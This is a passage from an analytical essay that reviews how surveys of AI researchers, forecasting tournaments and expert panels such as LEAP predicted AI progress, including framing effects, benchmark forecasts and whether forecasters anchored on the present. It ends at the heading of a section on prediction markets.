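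Adoption, by contrast, usually requires several things to all go right. The Picturephone had to be affordable, work well and offer something customers wanted. If three such conditions each had an independent 60% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be only 22%. This difference might explain why the same forecaster can underestimate what a technology will be able to do and overestimate how soon people will use it. Nobody has tested this explanation on a representative sample of old forecasts, but it is a reason to score predictions about AI's abilities separately from predictions about its effects on jobs or daily life.

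## Surveys of AI researchers

Most surveys of AI researchers ask when machines will be able to do something, whether or not anyone uses them for it. These surveys go back to 1972, and the outcomes of a few of the forecasts are now known.

### Polls from 1972 to 2013

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. He asked how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives his results as 1% for ten years, 17% for 20 years, 19% for 50 years and 25% for more than 50. These figures add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people rather than percentages. Either way, the median answer was 50 years, or about 2022.

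In 2006, a conference at Dartmouth College marked 50 years since the workshop there that founded the field. The organisers asked the audience for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never", so the median was beyond 2056. The expected date had receded by at least 34 years in the 34 years since the earlier survey. People might give such answers if they always placed human-level AI at a comfortable distance from the present. But progress had also been slower than many early researchers hoped, which was a good reason to postpone the date. The two surveys also had different audiences and questions.

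Smaller polls at meetings about artificial general intelligence (AGI) produced earlier dates. In 2009, 21 people at one such meeting gave even odds of an AI passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, passing a Turing test (conversing so well that a judge takes it for a person) by 2040, and doing Nobel-level research by 2045. In 2011, the median estimate for human-level AI among 35 people at another meeting was 2050.

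Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take a survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 responded. Their definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was less demanding than those in later surveys, requiring only that a machine could do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The 2040 date depended heavily on who replied. People from two AGI conferences supplied 72 responses, and their median was 2040. The median was 2048 among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of a Greek AI association and the field's most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom also left out anyone who answered "never". On the 90% question, 16.5% of respondents gave that answer, so 2075 is too early as a summary of the whole group.

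### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of large surveys of AI researchers. It invites people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals, and it has kept its questions almost the same since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the sample sizes for all four surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI by |
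|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The fourth survey, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents, and AI Impacts released the results in September 2026.

In these surveys, HLMI covers every task, not just most professions. AI Impacts told respondents to consider only whether HLMI would be feasible and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs, then averaged the curves. The date in the table is the year the average curve reaches 50%, so it can differ from the median respondent's answer.

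### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts asks for these pairs of years and probabilities in one of two formats, assigned at random. In the fixed-probabilities format, people are given a probability (10%, 50% or 90%) and say how many years it will be until the milestone is that likely. In the fixed-years format, they are given a number of years (10, 20 or 40 for HLMI) and say how likely the milestone is by then. Someone with a settled view should give answers that fit the same probability curve in either format.

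*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the wording of the question changed researchers' forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2023. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047, 24 years away, weights the two formats equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

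The raw answers show the same gap, so curve-fitting did not create it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers to each question. The second row covers full automation of labour, which the same survey asked about separately.

| Question | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within the stated number of years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10 years: 10%; 20 years: 30%; 40 years: 50% |
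| Full automation of labour | 40, 70 and 100 years | 10 years: 0%; 20 years: 2%; 50 years: 10% |

Respondents asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 20 years, while those asked how likely it was within 20 years gave a median answer of 30%. The gap also appears for a familiar job. When AI Impacts asked about retail salespeople, respondents given fixed years had a median estimate of a 50% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2043. Of those asked for a date instead, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

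Anchoring on the present could affect both groups. LeBoeuf and Shafir found that people who count forward from today tend to stop too soon, which would make dates too early in the fixed-probabilities format. People asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years may start from the fact that it does not exist and raise the probability from zero by too little, which would make dates too late in the fixed-years format. Alternatively, people may treat the years in the question as a hint about what range is sensible. The survey was not designed to separate these explanations.

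### All tasks and all occupations

A larger gap separates HLMI from full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts again asked about feasibility, not adoption. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI, when machines can do every task.

In 2023 the respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The two forecasts still differ when the questions use the same format. Asked for the chance within 20 years, respondents gave a median of 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. In *AI Impacts Survey: December 2023 Edition*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the contrast "makes no sense". He considers 2047 somewhat late but reasonable, and thinks researchers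 were probably reasoning more clearly about tasks than about occupations.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differed, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. People may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations", or thought about when employers would actually replace their staff despite being told to consider only feasibility. The full-automation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable.

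Thinking about today's jobs in this way might make it harder to imagine a world without them, much as example creatures constrained the students in the structured imagination experiments. If so, present-anchoring explains part of the gap. Researchers could test this by putting the same list of occupations before the HLMI question.

The AI researchers surveyed often expected work like their own to be among the last that machines could do. In their answers about the last occupation, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare had 56.

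### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski found that 2047 has been reported far more widely than 2116, although nothing in the survey makes it the better answer. He combined the existing responses to the two questions into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the usual HLMI figure, a difference twice as large as the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

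He is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement. If many people misread the occupations question as being about adoption, combining the two adds their mistake to the result. If instead both sets of answers are rough guesses about the same event, leaving one out makes researchers look surer than they are.

Adamczewski also changed the statistical methods. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers, but that type of curve cannot always pass through all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski used curves that match every answer exactly, which made little difference to the overall result. Using the median probability in each year instead of AI Impacts' mean made more difference, though he has very little confidence that the median is better.

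He recommends reporting how much individuals disagree. For 2048, a quarter of his curves showed less than a 1% chance and another quarter showed more than 60%. On full automation by 2100, one large group of people gave answers near 0% and another gave answers near 100%, so an average of the two describes a view that few of them held.

Respondents seem to have been unaware of how much they disagreed about the date of HLMI. When AI Impacts asked how much their views on it differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

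### The 13-year fall

The 2023 survey took place after what AI Impacts called "an eventful fourteen months". OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Google and Anthropic had released chatbots of their own. The year by which respondents gave even odds of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the six years before those fourteen months.

Changes to the survey do not seem to explain the fall. AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, but found that this had no notable effect on opinion. It used the same two formats in both years, and even the longer of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 result of 37 years.

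GPT-3, a direct ancestor of ChatGPT, came out in 2020, so the respondents, who had published AI research, had every chance to learn what it could do before the 2022 survey. If their expectations changed only once chatbots were widely used, they may have been reacting to how vivid the technology had become, although one could argue that they were responding to the latest systems.

A good forecast should barely change while events go roughly as expected, and should change quickly after a surprise. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) noted that the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had shortened by about eight years since 2016, from 45 to 37, mostly because time had passed. If respondents had still put HLMI 45 years away, the forecast date would have moved from 2061 to 2067. Instead it barely changed, moving to 2059, as it should have if progress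 over those six years was about what respondents expected.

The revisions in 2023 were also fairly consistent with each other. The wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for a 50% chance of full automation fell from 142 years to 93, both drops of about 35%. The wait for a 10% chance of HLMI fell from seven years to four, a slightly larger percentage drop, though rounding makes that figure imprecise. The respondents answered roughly as if AI were advancing one and a half times as fast as they had previously thought.

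A change like that takes many years off a distant date and few off a near one. This could be why the dates for 32 narrower tasks became earlier by an average of only one year. The dates for 11 of those tasks became later, so respondents were not just more excited about everything.

The fall therefore looks more like a reasonable response to new evidence than simple anchoring on the latest chatbots. But those systems were the main new evidence, so the surveys can't rule out a mix of the two.

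### Milestones that came early, on time and late

Respondents to the 2023 survey forecast when 39 specific tasks would become feasible for AI. AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year. The table compares some of these forecasts, and some from older polls, with what had happened by December 2026. "On time" means that AI could do the task within the period in which respondents gave it at least even odds.

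| Milestone | Survey | Even odds by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence at adult human level | 1972 | about 2022 | Late |
| Passing a third-grade school exam | 2009 | 2030 | Early |
| Nobel-level research | 2009 | 2045 | Early |
| Building a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | 2028 or sooner | On time |
| Fine-tuning a language model without help | 2023 | 2028 or sooner | On time |
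| Proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | Early |
| Solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Early |

The tally is four early, two on time and one late. Some of these verdicts are debatable because the surveys had no rules for deciding when a milestone had been reached. For example, there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely research of that standard. Other forecasts are too hard to judge, such as writing a song that could pass for a star's new release, or not yet due, such as installing the wiring in a new house, which respondents expected in about 2040.

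The count may overstate how cautious researchers were. All four early milestones were forecast for after 2026, and no milestone forecast for after 2026 can be late yet. Three of the four also rest on the same run of mathematical results, so they are closer to one surprise than three.

A fairer test would check how many of all the tasks that researchers in 2016 expected AI to achieve by 2026 were achieved by then. AI Impacts kept all the 2016 tasks in its later surveys, whether or not AI had already achieved them, so the later answers can't be used to determine which ones AI achieved on time.

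The 1972 median forecast, which put human-level AI in 2022, is the only median for human-level AI in these surveys whose date has passed. AI was plainly not at adult human level in 2022, so the typical respondent was too optimistic. The 1972 forecast may still turn out to be closer than the 2016 researchers' forecast of 2061.

### The forecast of 2054 for mathematics

In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

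The forecasts missed by slightly more than those dates suggest. AI Impacts asked when a laboratory could achieve the result within a year, so by its definition the task may have become feasible in late 2025. The respondents also had no reason to allow for the Clay Mathematics Institute's slow procedures, which affected forecasts on the LEAP panel.

A median of 30 years does not mean that researchers thought an early solution was impossible. If the chance were the same every year, a 30-year median would imply a chance of about 4.5% within the first two years:

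1 − 0.5^(2/30) ≈ 0.045

The list has dozens of tasks, so one or two surprises of this size would be unremarkable. People now discuss this forecast because it failed so badly.

Respondents expected AI in general to progress too slowly, and they also misjudged which tasks would be hard for it. The order in which AI became able to do the tasks is harder to explain as bad luck. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, respondents put solving a famous open problem furthest away, at 27 years, and proving publishable theorems next, at 22. They expected AI to wire a house in 17 years and to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper in 12.

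The chatbots of 2023 often failed at school mathematics, and researchers may have anchored on them, picturing future AI as an improved version of the same thing. They may also have assumed that what is hardest for people will be hardest for machines. Todd himself gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and having original insights. That was a reasonable worry about an ability nobody had yet seen, and someone could hold it without anchoring on current technology.

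Researchers' forecast date for mathematics moved from about 2050 in the 2023 survey to about 2054 in the 2024 survey, even though the models had improved. If researchers had just been following the latest systems, the date should have become earlier. Only about 250 people answered each task question in 2023, so the four-year change could be chance, but the result still suggests that a year of better models did little to change researchers' minds about mathematics.

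### Who responds, and what they know

About 15% of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey. Sarma and colleagues suggest that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

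AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that a 15% response rate is normal or high for such a large mailing, and that a similar recent survey got 4%. AI Impacts paid respondents and described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who did not respond. People with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who responded expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for this would make the overall date slightly earlier. But a person's background is only a rough guide to their opinions, and nobody knows what dates the 85% who did not respond would have given.

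Even if every researcher responded, critics could still object that building AI is a different skill from forecasting it. The date of HLMI depends not only on research but also on investment, computer chips and regulation, which people who train models may know little about. They also get no practice at forecasting, because nobody scores their answers. Grace and colleagues accept much of this, and AI Impacts says the results should be "treated as rough estimates". It argues that the surveys are still worth doing because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

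The framing effects support the objection. If asking for probabilities instead of years can double the predicted wait for HLMI, and asking about occupations instead of tasks can add almost 70 years, most respondents can't have had a firm date in mind. A reader who sees only "2047" will think researchers know much more than they do.

The mathematics forecast is harder for both sides to explain. Investment and regulation may have affected how soon AI could prove a famous theorem, but the question was mainly technical, so researchers' expertise should have helped them most with it.

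## Scored forecasts from tournaments and expert panels

Unlike surveys of researchers, tournaments and expert panels produce forecasts that the organisers later check, including those on questions where nothing surprising happened. This makes it harder to argue from famous failures alone.

From 2021 to 2023, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of the best AI scores on several benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and that the actual scores fell in the "far right tail" of their predicted ranges. Superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind made the largest errors. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt, who works on machine learning, did better.

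### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, ending just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
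|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice academic questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A good forecaster could be unlucky on any one of these questions. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models raise scores on all four tests together. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, about 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The right figure for each group is somewhere in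 between. The superforecasters were probably too pessimistic, while a single unexpected burst of progress could more easily explain the experts' errors.

The superforecasters also seem to have started from too low a figure for spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with the figures Epoch AI used in a model of AI timelines. The median superforecaster expected spending on the largest training run to be $35 million in 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. The superforecasters' forecasts up to 2050 implied growth of 6% to 11% a year, against Epoch AI's range of 34% to 91%. Expecting slower growth over such a long period can be sensible, because at 34% a year $60 million becomes about $120 billion after 26 years, and at 91% it becomes more than the world produces in a year. But this doesn't justify a 2024 forecast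 below the 2023 estimate.

### The same forecasters expected too much elsewhere

On the climate questions, participants erred in the opposite direction. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. For 2024, the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual 0.01 million. A forecast anchored on the industry's tiny size in 2022 would have been far more accurate.

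Individual participants also failed to beat two simple forecasts across the resolved questions, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. If participants had usually predicted change in the right direction but too little of it, they would have beaten the no-change forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the simple forecasts did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events, which didn't happen. The comparison is therefore a good warning against expecting change everywhere, but a weaker guide to a fast-moving field such as AI.

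Random error explains some of the inaccuracy of individual forecasts. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because taking a median cancels many errors that differ from person to person. It would not remove a bias towards the present that everyone shared. There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change forecast, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

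Although the superforecasters gave lower forecasts for AI, their overall accuracy was almost identical to that of experts answering questions in their own fields, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. A reply in the online discussion of Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* suggests discounting the superforecasters' views on AI because they answered before ChatGPT was released, did not seem to know much about AI, and had earned their status on short-range political questions. People who forecast politics learn that dramatic events seldom happen by the deadline. If superforecasters applied that lesson to AI benchmarks, their forecasts would look anchored on current scores but would actually reflect their experience with a different subject.

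An earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also produced errors in both directions, all on questions about AI. An analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, measures of research publishing and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. A general reluctance to predict change can't explain that pattern. Forecasters might have been anchored on benchmark scores in particular, or have misunderstood how quickly models turn computing power into higher scores.

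### Benchmarks in the 2025 AI Digest survey

In the AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025 and were mostly close. AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The last column of the table shows the rise predicted by the median respondent divided by the actual rise. This ratio is the linear *k* from the earlier formula, with the outcome used in place of the best available forecast.

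| Benchmark | Score given at first | Median forecast | Final score | Predicted rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |

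Judging these forecasts by the outcome is fairer than usual because the table includes all five benchmarks in the survey, and nobody chose them after seeing the results. On three of the five, the typical respondent predicted at least 94% of the rise or overshot it. OSWorld is harder to judge because its makers changed most of the tasks during the year.

The respondents' forecasts for Cybench were much too low, though their written reasons only partly suggest anchoring. Epoch AI found that some had expected the tasks to be hard without looking at the trend. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because a model that does well in hacking competitions attracts scrutiny. Someone who reasons this way may expect rapid progress and still forecast a low published score.

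FrontierMath offers a useful test of anchoring because the best score jumped while people were still submitting forecasts. OpenAI announced that its o3 model had reached about 25%, up from the previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Forecasters anchored on the current level should still have been too low after the jump, so the overshoot fits recency bias better. The Epoch AI writer who analyzed the forecasts thinks he made the same mistake. In May 2025 he expected the score to pass 50% by the end of the year and considered 75% a reasonable forecast.

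Some of the overshoot may have come from people starting at 25%, a score from OpenAI's own tests. Epoch AI, whose measurements decided the final result, measured a highest score of 18.7% for o3.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Their ranges contained it 86% to 87% of the time on three of the benchmarks, 76.5% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. Respondents were therefore roughly right about how uncertain to be, but they followed AI unusually closely, so their results do not show how well other groups would have done. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later.

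### Where the revenue forecast went wrong

The survey's largest miss was the forecast of AI companies' revenue described earlier, with a median of $16 billion against an outcome of $30.4 billion. We can split the miss into a part due to the stale starting figure ($4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion) and a part due to growth:

outcome / forecast = (real start / supplied start) × (actual growth / predicted growth)

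30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.40)

1.90 ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast. On a log scale, the outdated starting figure accounts for 48% of the error and underestimated growth for 52%. The outdated figure matters more here than in Epoch AI's calculation, which assumed revenue would triple, whereas the median forecast was 3.4 times the supplied figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion.

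This split assumes that respondents took $4.7 billion as the figure for the end of 2024. If they noticed that the OpenAI part dated from August and allowed for 16 months of growth, they predicted growth of only about 2.5 times a year, and the whole error was in their growth rate.

The first half of the error resembles anchoring on a supplied number, but no group in the survey saw a different starting figure, so respondents may just have trusted the organisers' number. The second half is even weaker evidence of anchoring, because the median forecast already allowed for more growth than the doubling or tripling that many respondents were extending. To get the right answer, they needed a reason to expect growth to speed up. They were also overconfident, since only 57.7% of their 80% ranges contained the true revenue.

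Respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Up to 0.45% of Americans had recently named computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and the median forecast was that 2% would do so by the end of 2025. The result was about 0.6%. The same respondents underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, which goes against the idea that forecasters underestimate what a technology can do and overestimate how fast people will adopt it.

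An outdated starting figure can hide an overestimate of growth. LEAP gave panellists a starting figure of 2% when it asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist. Murphy and colleagues explain that a later version of the underlying study implied 4.1% for November 2024. Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the actual figure was 5.7%. If the 4.1% and 5.7% figures are comparable, the share grew by about 40% when forecasters expected it to double, and their forecast was too low only because the starting figure was too low.

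### FrontierMath on the LEAP panel

LEAP asked panellists its FrontierMath question in mid-2025, when the best score was 19%. The deadlines in the question were the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030.

| Deadline | Median public forecast | Median expert forecast | Typical expert's 75th percentile | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 27% | 31% | 41.3% | about 41% |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | 94% by September 2026 |
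| End of 2030 | 50% | 75% | 93% | 94% by September 2026 |

The first forecast was low but not unreasonable, since the result fell just inside the range the typical expert considered fairly likely. The longer-range forecasts did much worse. Within about a year, AI had passed a level that the typical expert had given it only a 25% chance of exceeding by the end of 2030.

We can see how far the experts adjusted by comparing their forecasts with a straight-line extrapolation of the data they had. The best score had risen from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, or 1.8 percentage points a month. At that rate, it would reach 34% at the end of 2025 and 77% at the end of 2027. The median expert forecast was slightly below the extrapolation for 2025 and 22 points below it for 2027. The median forecast from the public was 39 points below it for 2027.

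A straight line may be the wrong trend, though, because benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve. One way to allow for this is to extend the log-odds of the score:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of problems solved. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 50% to about 67%. Extending the trend on this scale from the same two data points gives 77% for the end of 2025, which was far too high, and 98% for September 2026, which is close to the actual 94%.

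The two methods therefore give 34% and 77% for the end of 2025, and the experts' forecast of 31% was closer to the actual result than 77% was. Present-anchoring is a better explanation for the later forecasts, which were well below even the straight-line projection. Someone who expected 55% at the end of 2027 must have thought progress would soon slow.

Some panellists gave that reason. Murphy and colleagues quote a view, common among people with low forecasts, that the fastest progress was over and scores were approaching the flat part of the S-curve. A score of 19% is close to that plateau only if something will keep scores well below 100%. One mathematician suggested such an obstacle, describing language models as "linguistic pattern-replication machines" and doubting that they would ever excel at complex mathematics. This argument is closer to anchoring on a technology's current form,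 because it assumes that future systems will share the limits the forecaster sees in today's.

According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 revision by Epoch AI has since addressed errors in 42% of the test's problems. A correct solution can lose marks when the official answer is wrong, so some of the increase in scores could reflect better marking. LEAP's rules call for testing models on the original problems if possible, so the official result could be lower than 94%. The public's median forecast of 50% for 2030 was probably still too low, but the correction makes it uncertain by how much.

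Panellists' reasoning about the Millennium Prize Problems relied more openly on the past. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives median expert forecasts of about 10% by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030 for AI solving one or substantially helping. Many people with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one solution within *t* years is:

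1 − e^(−*t*/25)

This gives about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, very near the experts' medians. The same numbers follow from assuming that solutions keep arriving at the pace from before capable AI existed, and that AI helps with each of them. The match may be a coincidence, especially as the slow process for recognising a solution also lowered some forecasts. Still, it shows that the median expert made little allowance for AI changing the speed of mathematics by 2030.

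### Hard coding problems

LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, asked for forecasts of the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. Under LEAP's rules, the final answer cannot be lower than that score.

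The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the report pointed out that the set had only 15, and that each of the leading models had solved just one at the time of the LEAP survey. A forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems, one more than those models had solved, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would solve at least five of 15 about 16% of the time. The benchmark also records the best score among many models, which makes a high score by luck more likely.

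Some of the jump may therefore be noise, but that doesn't justify the 2030 forecast. The median expert expected the score to rise from one problem to five over five years, even though many models would get repeated attempts at the test. Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but he reports a best score of 53% at the end of 2025. That is much higher than the institute's 33%, perhaps because the set of problems changes over time. Both figures are well above what he and the median expert expected.

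### The 80% time horizon

In LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute gave them a starting figure of 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was the best measured value, and it was already close to the experts' median forecast for the end of the year.

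The experts' forecast implies one doubling about every seven months, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings and the survey opened 8.4 months before the end of the year. That matches METR's long-run trend, while the faster trend of one doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours. METR calculated those trends from the 50% horizon, but the comparison is fair if the 80% horizon grows at a similar rate.

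In early 2025, forecasters had good reason to doubt that the faster pace would last. By April 2026 they had another year of data, and the median expert's forecast still matched the slower trend. This is one of the better pieces of evidence for present-anchoring on the panel. But the 1.5-hour figure may also have been out of date. Todd says AI reached three hours in April, which probably refers to when the model appeared, since METR did not publish its measurement until May. If so, panellists were forecasting from a level the best model had already passed.

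The experts' longer-range forecast implies a much sharper slowdown. They gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so the horizon would double every seven months in 2026 and then every 29 to 39 months. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, and the public by 2037.

Some of this slowdown may come from the wording of the questions. LEAP asked for a horizon at a fixed date in one question and for a date in the other, and switching between these two forms has moved researchers' forecasts of HLMI by many years. Some experts may also have expected shortages of money or computing power. But a sudden change from seven months per doubling to more than two years is a strong prediction that needs a specific reason.

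### Todd's explanation of his own errors

In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI who had joined LEAP in August 2025, reviewed how his forecasts had turned out. Of the five formal forecasts he counts, three fell within his stated ranges and two were much too low. He also thinks about half of the informal predictions in his March 2025 article were too slow.

He says he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but that date looks wrong because LEAP had no deadline then. He probably gave 32% for the end of 2025, when the result was about 41%. His miss would then be about 9 percentage points, much smaller than the gap between 32% and the 94% reached in September 2026. His forecast of 97% for 2030 was far higher than the median expert's, and AI almost reached it four years early.

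Todd gives two main reasons why his forecasts were too slow. First, in early 2025 he could not tell whether AI would continue on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older one, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued. Choosing a midpoint, like the cautious forecaster in the earlier example, is not in itself present-anchoring. Second, Todd says he gave too little weight to further acceleration, but we can't tell whether he should have given it more without knowing what evidence he had.

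His second reason is that he had not fully appreciated how logarithmic scales work. When progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone counting percentage points would expect 10% to become only 12%. He showed this exponential growth bias despite following AI professionally and already having the data to avoid it. The doubling rule only works while scores are low, because a score cannot exceed 100%.

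Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people had forecast AI capabilities well "simply by taking log-linear graphs seriously", even when the results sounded like science fiction. If so, at least some of the progress was foreseeable from published trends. But we notice these people because their trends continued. The writer at Epoch AI who expected more than 50% on FrontierMath in 2025 had also taken a rapid trend seriously. A fair test would include everyone who extended such a graph, including those whose graphs later flattened.

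Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated progress, superforecasters and the public most of all, and that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. The leaders' remarks are harder to score than LEAP's forecasts, and nobody has scored a full list of them. Some were far too optimistic. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Elon Musk writing in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025.

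Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. He predicted that the 80% time horizon would be six hours at the end of 2026, and in October he thought this was on track. Going from 1.5 hours to six means two doublings in 8.4 months, which is close to the faster trend. He also predicted that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but he now thinks this may be too high.

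## Prediction markets and forecasts that are revised over time

Most surveys and tournaments record each person's forecast once or a few times. Prediction markets and sites such as Metaculus keep a running record, so we can look for repeated revisions in one direction long before anyone knows the outcome. Such revisions are a sign that forecasters are adjusting too little each time.

### Why good forecasts change unpredictably

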